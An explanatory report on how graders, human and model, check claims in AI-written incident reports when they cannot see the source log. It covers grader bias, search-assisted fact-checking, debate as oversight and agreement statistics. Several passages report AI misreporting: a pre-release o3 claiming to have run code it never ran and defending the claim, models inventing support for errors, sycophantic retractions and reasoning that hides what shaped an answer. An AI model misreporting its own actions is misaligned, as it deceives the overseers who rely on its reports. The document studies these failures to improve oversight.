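Graders differ partly because they have preferences unrelated to accuracy. *Judging the Judges* measured two of these preferences by showing models pairs of answers that should have been rated equal. In the length test, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The style test used the markdown comparison described earlier, on a larger set of pairs. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

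| Grader | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five date from 2024 or 2025. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests that better graders are less biased towards long answers. The bias towards answers with meaningless padding was 0.55 for a very small Qwen model and still about 0.13 for the strongest models tested.

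A model's preference for its own family is harder to measure, because a family may earn high marks by writing better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare answers from all four. To measure bias, the researchers compared the support a family's answers received from its own grader with the support the same answers received from the other three. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and the range across the four families was 3.4 to 8.4. A simpler measure, how much more a grader supports its own family than the others, gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but it also reflects the quality of the answers, and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

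Familiar wording may explain much of this bias. Graders could more easily predict text from their own model family, and the estimated bias shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, though they don't claim that familiarity causes the bias. Not all models favor their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

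These studies measured which answer a model prefers, so they don't show how many false claims a biased grader would miss. They are still a good reason to choose a grader from a different model family than the model that wrote the report.

A grader's errors can end up in the report if the author model revises it to satisfy the grader. Kumar and colleagues tested this on answers that had to follow instructions. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model acted on comments from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any comments, the answers met 87%. An incident report could get worse in the same way, because a false alarm could lead the author model to change a true claim.

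### Adding a web search

A grader that can't see the log can still search the web. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested how much searching helps with AI-written reports. They asked GPT-4o to write news stories from prompts that contained mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 697 claims by hand from 47 of these stories and found through their own searches that 165 were true and 532 false. GPT-4o then judged every claim, first from memory and then with up to five search results. The table shows the change in each kind of verdict with search results.

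| GPT-4o's verdict | All claims | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% → 69% | 87% → 67% | 38% → 70% |
| Correct, but for a wrong reason | 0.7% → 1.6% | 0% → 0.6% | 0.9% → 1.9% |
| Wrong | 4.7% → 13% | 2.4% → 15% | 5.5% → 13% |
| No verdict | 45% → 16% | 11% → 18% | 56% → 16% |

With search, GPT-4o left 112 claims without a verdict, down from 315 when it relied on memory, but its wrong verdicts rose from 33 to 92. This was partly because it judged more claims, but the share of its verdicts that were wrong also rose, from 9% to 16%. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing.

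Search results improved GPT-4o's overall accuracy only because it did better on false claims; it did worse on true ones. Three quarters of the claims in the experiment were false, but most real reports have a much smaller share. If GPT-4o had the same success rates on a 400-claim report about public events with only 8 false claims, it would catch about 3 of them from memory and reject 10 true claims. With search results, it would catch about 6 and reject 57 true claims.

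GPT-4o also gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which a search found nothing, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. The researchers suggest that it treated the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false. Guessing this way is usually right when most claims are false, but it would wrongly reject true claims that a search can't confirm, such as those about a private server log.

Newer models can search more persistently and read whole pages, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but little-known subjects are probably still harder to check. In this study, GPT-4o working from memory failed on 80% of claims from local stories and 39% of claims from national and international ones, counting missing verdicts and wrong reasons as failures.

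### Comparing several reports on the same data

Someone with access to the log can run the author model again and give the grader three or more reports instead of one. The grader or another model then checks their claims for disagreements. If one report puts the number of retries at three and another puts it at zero, at least one of them is wrong. The grader doesn't need to see the log to make this comparison.

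*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested whether comparing a model's answers with one another can reveal false statements. The researchers had GPT-3 write passages about people without sources, then generated 20 more passages about each person and checked every sentence of the original against them. Made-up details tend to change from one passage to the next, while facts the model learned in training tend to recur. Sentences that conflicted with the other passages were more likely to be false.

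Different wording can hide agreement, since "three retries" and "it tried again three times" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then measures how spread out the answers are:

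*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose that six of ten reports give three retries, three give none and one gives a single retry. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten give three retries, it is 0. For longer texts, the researchers split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those.

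*LUQ* (2024) extended the comparison to longer passages by checking each sentence against other passages the model wrote on the same subject. Passages with higher uncertainty scores tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.85 for Gemini Pro. This shows that the method can pick out a model's less reliable passages, which is easier than deciding whether a particular claim is false.

These tests mostly involved models writing from memory, where errors often vary because the model doesn't know the answer. A model that reads a log can make the same error every time because of something in the log. The log may use a different time zone than the model assumes, or the export may have cut off the last hour. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects arbitrary errors, not those a model makes consistently.

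If each of three reports gets a claim wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability *e*³, which is 0.1% when *e* is 10%. If the error is shared, all three are wrong with probability *e*, or 10%, and the second and third reports add no information.

Real cases lie somewhere in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes the overlap between graders' errors with a single correlation, ρ, and the same model can describe reports. It treats some claims as harder than others, so that the chance of an error varies from claim to claim around an average of *e*. The chance that all three reports are wrong is then

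*a*(*a* + 1)(*a* + 2) / [*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)], with *s* = 1/ρ − 1 and *a* = *e s*.

The next table applies this to the incident report, assuming that each report gets 40 of the 400 claims wrong on average, that all three cover the same points, and that reports that get the same claim wrong give the same wrong answer, as they would on a yes-or-no point. Independent mistakes about a number would usually differ, which would make them easier to notice.

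| Correlation of errors | Chance that all three are wrong | False claims on which all three agree | True claims in the first report that another contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.1% | 0.4 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 4 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 15 | 29 |
| 1 (shared) | 10% | 40 | 0 |

When the reports share the same errors, they agree perfectly and look most trustworthy. Even in the first row, about 40 of the first report's 108 disputed claims would be false, so the grader would still need a way to settle each dispute.

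Using different models for the three reports helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families didn't make graders' errors independent when the graders all had the same instructions. Varying the instructions, the format of the log and the order in which models read it may help more, because a mistake that depends on one of these is less likely to appear in every report.

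Voting has the same weakness. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each claim five times and took the majority verdict, which was wrong 42 times, compared with 33 for a single run. In Ghafouri's study, combining six graders raised the score only to 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single grader. The average grader caught 49% of misreported values, but a majority vote caught only 35%, because it misses any error that most graders miss.

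Generating several reports is more useful for finding omissions. If just one mentions the muted alert, the grader has enough to ask about it. If each report has a 70% chance of leaving the alert out, independent of the others, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will include it. That chance is lower if the models share a tendency to treat the alert as unimportant.

### Questioning the author model

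The grader can also ask the model that wrote the report which log lines a claim comes from, what else those lines could mean and how sure it is of the claim. The model may explain the claim, quote the log or retract the claim. It needs to have the log open when it answers, because an answer based only on its own report adds no evidence about what happened.

Models sometimes invent support for their mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. After giving a wrong answer, the models often justified it with further false statements, such as an incorrect factorisation. When shown these statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models often had the knowledge to reject them.

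A newer model, an early version of OpenAI's o3, defended actions it had never taken. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, tested it for their 2025 report *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it gave a supposedly prime number that it said it had generated and tested with a program. When the user showed that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. An author model could likewise defend its account of the retries by describing a log search it never performed.

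Models can also give in too easily when challenged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, told models that they didn't think an answer was right and asked if the models were sure. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. A retraction is therefore weak evidence that a claim was false unless the model retracts true claims much less often than false ones. The grader can test this by challenging a few claims she already knows are true.

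Asking a model how it reached a conclusion is no more reliable, because its explanation can look complete and still leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

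Such explanations can even make a grader worse. When Ghafouri gave her graders the agent's own reasoning in addition to the hospital data and the agent's actions, their overall score didn't improve, and their detection of misreported values fell by 0.18. Yao and colleagues found signs that models are less accurate when judging their own claims. GPT-4o gave wrong verdicts on 4.7% of claims from its own stories and 1.4% of claims from another model's (GLM's), although the two sets of stories differed in difficulty.

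A verbatim quotation with its line number is the most useful thing to request. A simple program, or a person with access, can then confirm that the line exists without showing the grader the rest of the log. If Log B is the real one, the model can't quote real entries for retries at 02:15, 02:17 and 02:19. It might quote the entry at 02:22, "Migration starts again", but the grader would see that this came after the deletion at 02:20, so it doesn't support the claim.

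Each question should go to a fresh copy of the model that has the log but not the report. A neutral question, such as "What did the agent do between 02:14 and 02:20?", keeps the report's answer out of the prompt, which removes one reason the model might repeat a mistake. It may still misread the log in the same way.

### Debate before a judge who can't read the source

In a debate, two models with access to the source argue for opposite answers, and a judge without access decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose when the opponent has the same information.

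*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of debate. It used difficult questions about long stories, and each question had one correct and one wrong answer. Two debaters could read the story, and each argued for its assigned answer over several rounds. The judge could read only the debate. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if its exact words appeared there.

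| Judge | No story and no debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 88% correct |
| Language models | 48% correct | 76% correct |

Debate helped a great deal, since guessing would be right half the time. Judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because persuasive writing from a single model can make judgments less accurate, as in the study by Wen and colleagues.

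But the gain of 28 points combines the value of debate with the value of seeing part of the source. Judges in the first column saw none of the story, while judges in the second saw passages that two well-informed debaters had chosen to quote, with a guarantee that the quotations were genuine.

In an earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write arguments for the right and wrong answers to questions about long texts. Readers who hadn't seen the full text weren't more accurate when they were given these arguments, but they were when given passages that a person had selected from the text. The debates were only one turn long, so rebuttals might still help.

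A small part of the source can be nearly as useful as all of it. Kumar and colleagues gave a model only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source on average. The model kept 98% of its ability to find errors, though it raised slightly more false alarms. So a debate judge who sees the right quotations may be closer to a grader with the whole source than to one with no access. A fair test of debate would compare its judges with others who see the same verified quotations but none of the arguments.

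Consultancy can partly substitute for that test, since a consultant can also quote from the source. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Having an opposing debater seems to help, perhaps because the opponent quotes passages that a lone consultant would leave out.

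Later results with models are mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tested. Debate also beat unaided judges on reading tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information, debate had no consistent advantage over a judge answering alone. This fits the idea that debate works mainly by passing information from the source to the judge, which is what a grader without the log needs.

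*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested whether debate still works when models train to win. Judges became slightly more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants to persuade did not improve the judges' accuracy. Like most of the positive results, this one comes from questions about stories.

Reports are a harder case because they don't come with a pair of answers, one of which is right, so someone has to choose the claims to debate and write the alternatives. Debating all 400 claims would produce many false alarms. If a judge is right 88% of the time on true and false claims alike, and only 8 of the 400 are false, she will catch about 7 of them and reject about 47 true ones. Debate makes more sense for a few important claims that other checks have already called into question, such as those about the retries if the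 repeated reports disagree about them.

The rules on quotation also need to suit the material. If Log B is real, the honest debater has to show that the retries didn't happen, which no single line can prove. That requires quoting every entry from 02:14 to 02:20, with confirmation that none is missing. A rule that allows only short, separate quotations would help the debater arguing for the retries. The opposing model could also challenge omissions, for example by quoting the muted alert at 02:13, if the rules let it argue that the report is misleading instead of just disputing its claims.

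## How far graders agree

Without the source data, nobody can check the graders' verdicts directly, so organisations often rely on agreement instead. Two or more graders judge the same claims independently, and someone counts how often their verdicts match. Frequent disagreement is a warning, because when one grader passes a claim and another flags it under the same standard, one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because graders can make the same mistake. For example, two graders who both believed a report's claim about three retries would agree whether or not the real log supported it.

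### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of claims on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but graders who pass almost everything will score highly even if they barely read the report. Three common coefficients try to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. All three have the form

(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *A* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *E* is the share expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative number means less than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate *E*. In the table, *f₁* and *f₂* are the shares of claims that the two graders flag, *f* is the average of those shares, *n* is the total number of verdicts and *m* is the number of flags among them.

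| Coefficient | What counts as chance | *E* for pass-or-flag verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each grader keeps her own flagging rate but picks the claims at random | *f₁f₂* + (1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Someone shuffles all the verdicts together and deals them out again in pairs | 1 − 2*m*(*n* − *m*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)] |
| Gwet's AC1 | Graders guess on some claims, and guess less often the more one verdict dominates | 2*f*(1 − *f*) |

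The usual formula for alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is equivalent. Alpha can also handle several graders, missing verdicts and ordered scales such as 1 to 5.

For AC1, Gwet assumed that graders guess only on claims they find hard, and that two verdicts match half the time when guessing is involved. He estimated the amount of guessing from how evenly the verdicts are split. If graders flag half the claims, *E* is 0.5, and if they flag almost none, *E* is close to 0. Kappa's *E* is instead close to 1 in that second case, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually match by chance. When both graders flag the same share of claims, the two values of *E* add up to 1.

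### 90% agreement and no shared error

Suppose two graders rate 100 claims from the incident report. Both pass 90 of them, and each flags 5 that the other passes, so their percentage agreement is 90%.

Each grader passes 95 claims, so kappa's *E* is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Alpha, which pools the 190 passes and 10 flags, is also about −0.05. For AC1, *E* is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. Agreement on the same verdicts is therefore slightly worse than chance under kappa and alpha but close to perfect under AC1.

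The next table compares this pair with two others that also agree on 90 claims and disagree on 10.

| | Both pass | Both flag | Only one flags | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Share of each grader's flags that the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 90 | 0 | 5 + 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Second pair | 85 | 5 | 5 + 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Third pair | 45 | 45 | 5 + 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |

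Kappa and alpha rise as the graders find more of the same errors, while AC1 falls slightly. The last column is usually the most useful for grading reports, because people commission the rating to find errors. The first pair's 90% agreement consists entirely of claims that neither grader flagged. If the company rejected only the claims that both graders flagged, it would accept the whole report. If it rejected every flagged claim, it would reject 10. One grader must be wrong about each of those 10 claims, but the counts don't show which one. All 10 could be false, with each grader missing half of them, or all 10 could be true.

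AC1 can be high even when graders agree only by chance, a weakness its supporters tend to play down. Two graders who each flagged 5 of the 100 claims at random would agree on 90.5% of them on average and have an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly above the first pair's. But kappa is unstable when errors are rare. If the first pair had shared just one of their five flags, kappa would have been 0.16 instead of −0.05. If both graders had passed every claim, kappa would have been undefined, because its formula would have given 0 divided by 0.

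In practice, a higher percentage of agreement can also come with a lower coefficient. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two annotators with fact-checking experience judged statements that a model had extracted from articles. They agreed on 87% of 100 statements when deciding whether each could be understood on its own, but alpha was only 0.255 because they had judged most of them clear. When they sorted the same statements into four kinds of evidence, they agreed on 58%, yet alpha was 0.441. Chance matches are less likely with four categories, so the lower percentage represents more agreement beyond chance.

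No single agreement coefficient can replace the four counts it is calculated from: how many items both graders passed, how many both flagged, and how many each grader flagged alone. With those counts, a reader can calculate any of the coefficients and see whether the graders found the same errors.

### Hallucinations that only one reviewer saw

The first pair in the table is invented, but a study from Iceland found something very similar. The University of Iceland runs a public information service about the European Union, and researchers tested an AI version of it before a referendum on resuming membership talks. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, judged 449 answers on seven yes-or-no questions. They saw each answer with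 links to its sources and couldn't see one another's verdicts.

At least two reviewers judged 82 of the answers. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

| Question about the answer | Agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scope? | 87.8% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reads well? | 77.2% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Free of hallucinations? | 73.5% | 0.66 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
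| Factually accurate? | 75.6% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Relevant sources? | 75.6% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Answers the question? | 65.9% | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Publishable with minor edits? | 63.0% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Reviewers agreed most about scope and least about whether an answer was publishable, by both percentage agreement and AC1. A verdict on publication combines many smaller judgements, which reviewers can weigh differently. The ranking of the other questions depends on the coefficient. Reviewers agreed equally often about accuracy and the relevance of sources, but agreement on accuracy was higher than on relevance by AC1 and lower by kappa.

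Einarsson and colleagues prefer AC1 and treat the negative kappa for hallucinations as an example of the "kappa paradox", in which a high expected agreement leaves little room for a positive score. That explanation is correct, but the negative kappa is still informative. The percentage agreement and AC1 together imply that about one verdict in eight reported a hallucination. At that rate, if two reviewers judge each answer and never both report a hallucination in it, they would disagree on about a quarter of the answers, which is roughly the observed rate. So the reviewers seem hardly ever to have found a hallucination in the same answer, which most readers would not guess from an AC1 of 0.66.

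Many researchers follow a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch that calls kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. On this scale, the same Icelandic verdicts on factual accuracy show "fair" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1.

These are rough estimates, as the researchers acknowledge. They sent out unreviewed answers first, to cover as many as possible, so any two reviewers had only 11 to 22 answers in common. Reviewers also flagged 128 sources as untrustworthy, irrelevant or out of date. But two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure agreement on the study's main result. If a company had a second person grade 18% of the incident report's 400 claims, the same share as in Iceland, 72 claims would be graded twice. At an error rate of 2%, only one or two of those would be false, so the company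 would learn almost nothing about whether its graders find the same errors.

### Experts checking news claims

Graders sometimes disagree for reasons other than a missed error. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from chatbots' answers about politics. They saw the claim, the question, the full answer and its date, and could look for evidence in outside sources. They were instructed to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous.

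The experts' agreement on whether a claim was true, measured by alpha, was 0.47 on about 200 claims used to develop the test and 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51) on about 300 new ones. They agreed much more about whether an answer was politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72.

The experts also recorded their reasoning, which showed that most disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they add up to "most states". The same problem could arise with a claim in an incident report that the agent "repeatedly" tried to avoid deleting files. Even after counting the attempts in the log, graders could disagree about whether there were enough to count as "repeatedly".

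Better instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. When experts classified sources as scholarly, journalistic and so on, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after Wilde and colleagues refined the guidelines. For claims, they had more senior experts settle the disputes, then used the resulting verdicts to test a model grader. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of its verdicts of one kind that are right) with recall (the share of claims of that kind it identifies). Its average F1 across supported and unsupported claims was 0.69, or 0.75 when weighted by the number of claims of each kind.

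The weighted figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose the 300 claims so that 20% were unsupported, and a grader that passed every claim would have a weighted F1 of 0.71 but an unweighted F1 of only 0.44. The two published scores imply an F1 of roughly 0.8 for supported claims and 0.6 for unsupported ones, so the model was noticeably worse at identifying unsupported claims, which is the most important part of the job.

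Some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been errors by the experts. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the model had rejected and experts had passed. In 60% of these cases, the model was right or the claim was arguably wrong. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when in fact some remained.

The 20% also affects the alpha. When the researchers applied their model grader to four chatbots, it marked between 0.85% and 4.3% of each one's claims false. If two graders each catch 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.34 when 20% of the claims are unsupported but only 0.10 when 3% are. A published coefficient therefore applies to reports with a similar error rate, and a grader who can't see the source data doesn't know the error rate.

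### Experts comparing whole reports

Agreement is also modest when experts judge long reports as a whole. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four with doctorates, to compare AI-written reports on computer science questions. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports and awarding them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gave 600 comparisons between pairs of reports.

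The experts gave the same result in 55.0% of the comparisons. If all three possible outcomes (either report wins, or they tie) were equally common, experts who guessed would agree about 33% of the time, and the agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.33. The corrected figure would be lower if ties were rare.

Agreement depends heavily on how ties are counted. It is 55.0% if a comparison counts as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. The paper reports that giving half credit for these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but this can't be right as described. The experts disagreed on 45% of the comparisons, so half credit could add at most 22.5 percentage points, for a total of 77.5%. The researchers may have given full credit, which would allow 82.9%.

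Agreement also depended on which systems the experts compared. It was 73.1% for two systems of clearly different quality and 55.3% for the two best. It is easier to agree on the winner when one report is obviously better, so an organisation could raise its graders' agreement by including a few terrible reports, without making the graders any better at judging the good ones.

Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in taste. One expert's preferences followed her own ratings of how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to citations. Such experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about which report is better. This is another reason to ask graders to judge the accuracy of each claim separately, because their disagreements are then easier to interpret.

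### Does agreement fall when graders see less?

It seems plausible that graders who share the source data will agree more, because they can look up the answer instead of relying on their impressions. In *GenAudit* (2024), two annotators corrected model-written summaries using the original documents, and kappa for the words they changed was 0.63. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison, because it had pairs of annotators do two related tasks. Alpha was 0.76 when they decided whether a given passage supported a statement and 0.51 when they decided whether a statement was factual. The researchers suggest that clinicians' differing knowledge and experience affected the second task.

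| Study | What the graders judged | What they had to go on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | Whether a passage supports a statement | The passage | Alpha 0.76 |
| *GenAudit* | Which words in a summary are wrong | The original document | Kappa 0.63 |
| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | Whether a statement is factual | Medical evidence and their own knowledge | Alpha 0.51 |
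| Wilde and colleagues | Whether a news claim is true | Any outside source they could find | Alpha 0.39 |
| Einarsson and colleagues | Whether an answer is accurate | Links to the answer's sources | Alpha 0.36 |

The order of the rows fits the idea, but the table is weak evidence for it. The medical study merged "supports" and "partly supports" before calculating the 0.76, which removed one source of disagreement. The Icelandic reviewers judged whole answers, while the others judged single statements or words. The share of errors surely differed too, and that alone can change a coefficient a lot. Even the order depends on the measure, because using the Icelandic AC1 of 0.61 would put the last row almost level with the second.

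None of these studies gave comparable graders the same claims with different levels of access to the source and then compared their agreement, so whether access affects agreement remains an open question. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, models saw the same claims with and without the source, but the results described earlier concern accuracy rather than agreement.

There is also good reason to doubt that graders must agree less without the source data. Suppose that 8 of the incident report's 400 claims are false, and that two graders with only the text accept every claim, so they agree on 100% of them. If they then receive the log, and each independently finds 85% of the false claims without rejecting any true ones, they will disagree on about two claims. Their agreement falls to 99.5%, although each now catches most of the errors. Kappa, undefined before, is now about 0.85.

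If the same graders guess when data is missing, each from her own experience, they could agree much less often than they would with the log. The effect of access therefore depends partly on what graders do when they can't tell. A "cannot tell" option would make this visible. Two graders who both answer "cannot tell" on the retries agree for a good reason, and an experiment on access should count those answers separately from shared passes.

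### What more graders can and cannot fix

Each grader's score reflects both what graders tend to see in a report and that grader's own mood, taste or lapses of attention. Averaging several scores helps because these individual influences differ between graders and partly cancel out.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, measured this with five models that scored the quality of research reports. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports instead of differences between graders or random noise. It was 0.48 for a single model giving one overall score, and 0.82 for the average of all five. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* graders is

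*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one grader. With *r* = 0.48 and *k* = 5, this gives the same 0.82. Two graders would reach 0.65, three 0.73 and ten 0.90, so the first few additions help most.

The formula treats any variation in scores that the graders share as a real difference between reports. If all the graders are more lenient towards fluent text, they will all score a polished report higher, which raises the reliability figure. The table shows how well the average score would track the reports' true accuracy in two cases, assuming that a single grader has a reliability of 0.5. In the first case, all the variation the graders share reflects accuracy. In the second, only half of it does, and the other half comes from a style preference unrelated to accuracy.

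| Graders | Reliability of the average | Correlation with accuracy, no shared bias | Correlation with accuracy, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Reliability is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one applies. If graders share a bias, even an unlimited number of them would track accuracy no better than a single unbiased grader. A bias that raised every report's score by the same amount would be even harder to notice, because it wouldn't change the ranking.

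Han and colleagues found that graders can agree less with each other while agreeing more with experts. When the researchers told five models which aspects of quality to consider, agreement among the models (alpha) fell from 0.46 to 0.32, but they matched the experts' choice between two reports 77% of the time, up from 68%. Adding a specialist's notes on what each report should contain raised alpha to 0.55 and the match with experts to 84%. The notes gave the models information about the subject that the instructions did not contain.

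Adjusting a model grader to match people can also pass on a bias those people share. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had three experts score 120 reports and then adjusted a model grader's instructions until its scores came close to the experts' average. The remaining gap in quality scores was 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An average of three experts' scores is more stable than one person's score, but if all three trusted confident prose too much, the adjustments would have led the model to do the same.

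When graders disagree, it can be hard to tell whose bias is responsible. Hwang and colleagues scored their reports with six model graders, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately. The models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92. The models matched the experts' preferences in only 51.5% to 57.1% of comparisons, about as often as the experts matched one another (55.0%).

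The main model grader and the experts disagreed systematically about reports from a research tool called Elicit, which the model ranked second of six and the experts ranked fifth. The researchers converted every report to the same format, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts than the company intended. If so, the experts may have shared a bias that the model did not, and having more experts read the same converted reports would only have made the wrong ranking look more reliable.

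## Finding out whether graders are right

The most direct way to test graders is to mix claims already known to be true or false in with the ordinary ones, then compare the graders' verdicts on the known claims with the truth. A grader's verdicts on the known false claims show her sensitivity, and her verdicts on the known true claims show her specificity.

### Making and hiding the items

Someone who can read the source data has to prepare the items, even if the graders never see that data. For a true item, she picks a claim from the report and confirms it in the log. For a false item, she changes a confirmed claim, for example from 212 deleted files to 221.

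Changing a claim to make it false can produce a true one if the organiser hasn't confirmed the original. If Log B is the real one, the agent deleted the backups without retrying the migration. An organiser who trusted the report might write "the agent deleted the files before any retry" as a false item, even though it is true.

Published answers can be wrong too. SciFact is a set of scientific claims with official answers, each meant to be based on a paper's abstract. Huang and colleagues looked at 29 cases where their checking agent disagreed with the official answer, and in 12 the abstract didn't support the official answer. One official answer was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the abstract's finding of no convincing link applied only to common variants of the gene.

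The false items need the same length, tone and format as the other claims, or graders will recognise them. Graders who have only the text can test this, because they should do no better than guessing on the 221 files. If they flag altered numbers more often than original ones, they are recognising the altered items by something other than the facts.

It also helps to read every item before using it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes model-written test items, some of them cut short by a length limit. This fault produced a false finding about how model graders behave. Four further checks, including larger samples and a replication, made the finding look more convincing. Nobody noticed the missing text until someone read the items.

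### Planted errors and natural errors

A test with planted errors is informative only if they are about as hard to spot as the report's own errors, and some are easier. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, used a model to insert contradictions into research papers. Human raters read 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer could therefore have noticed some of the errors from the writing alone.

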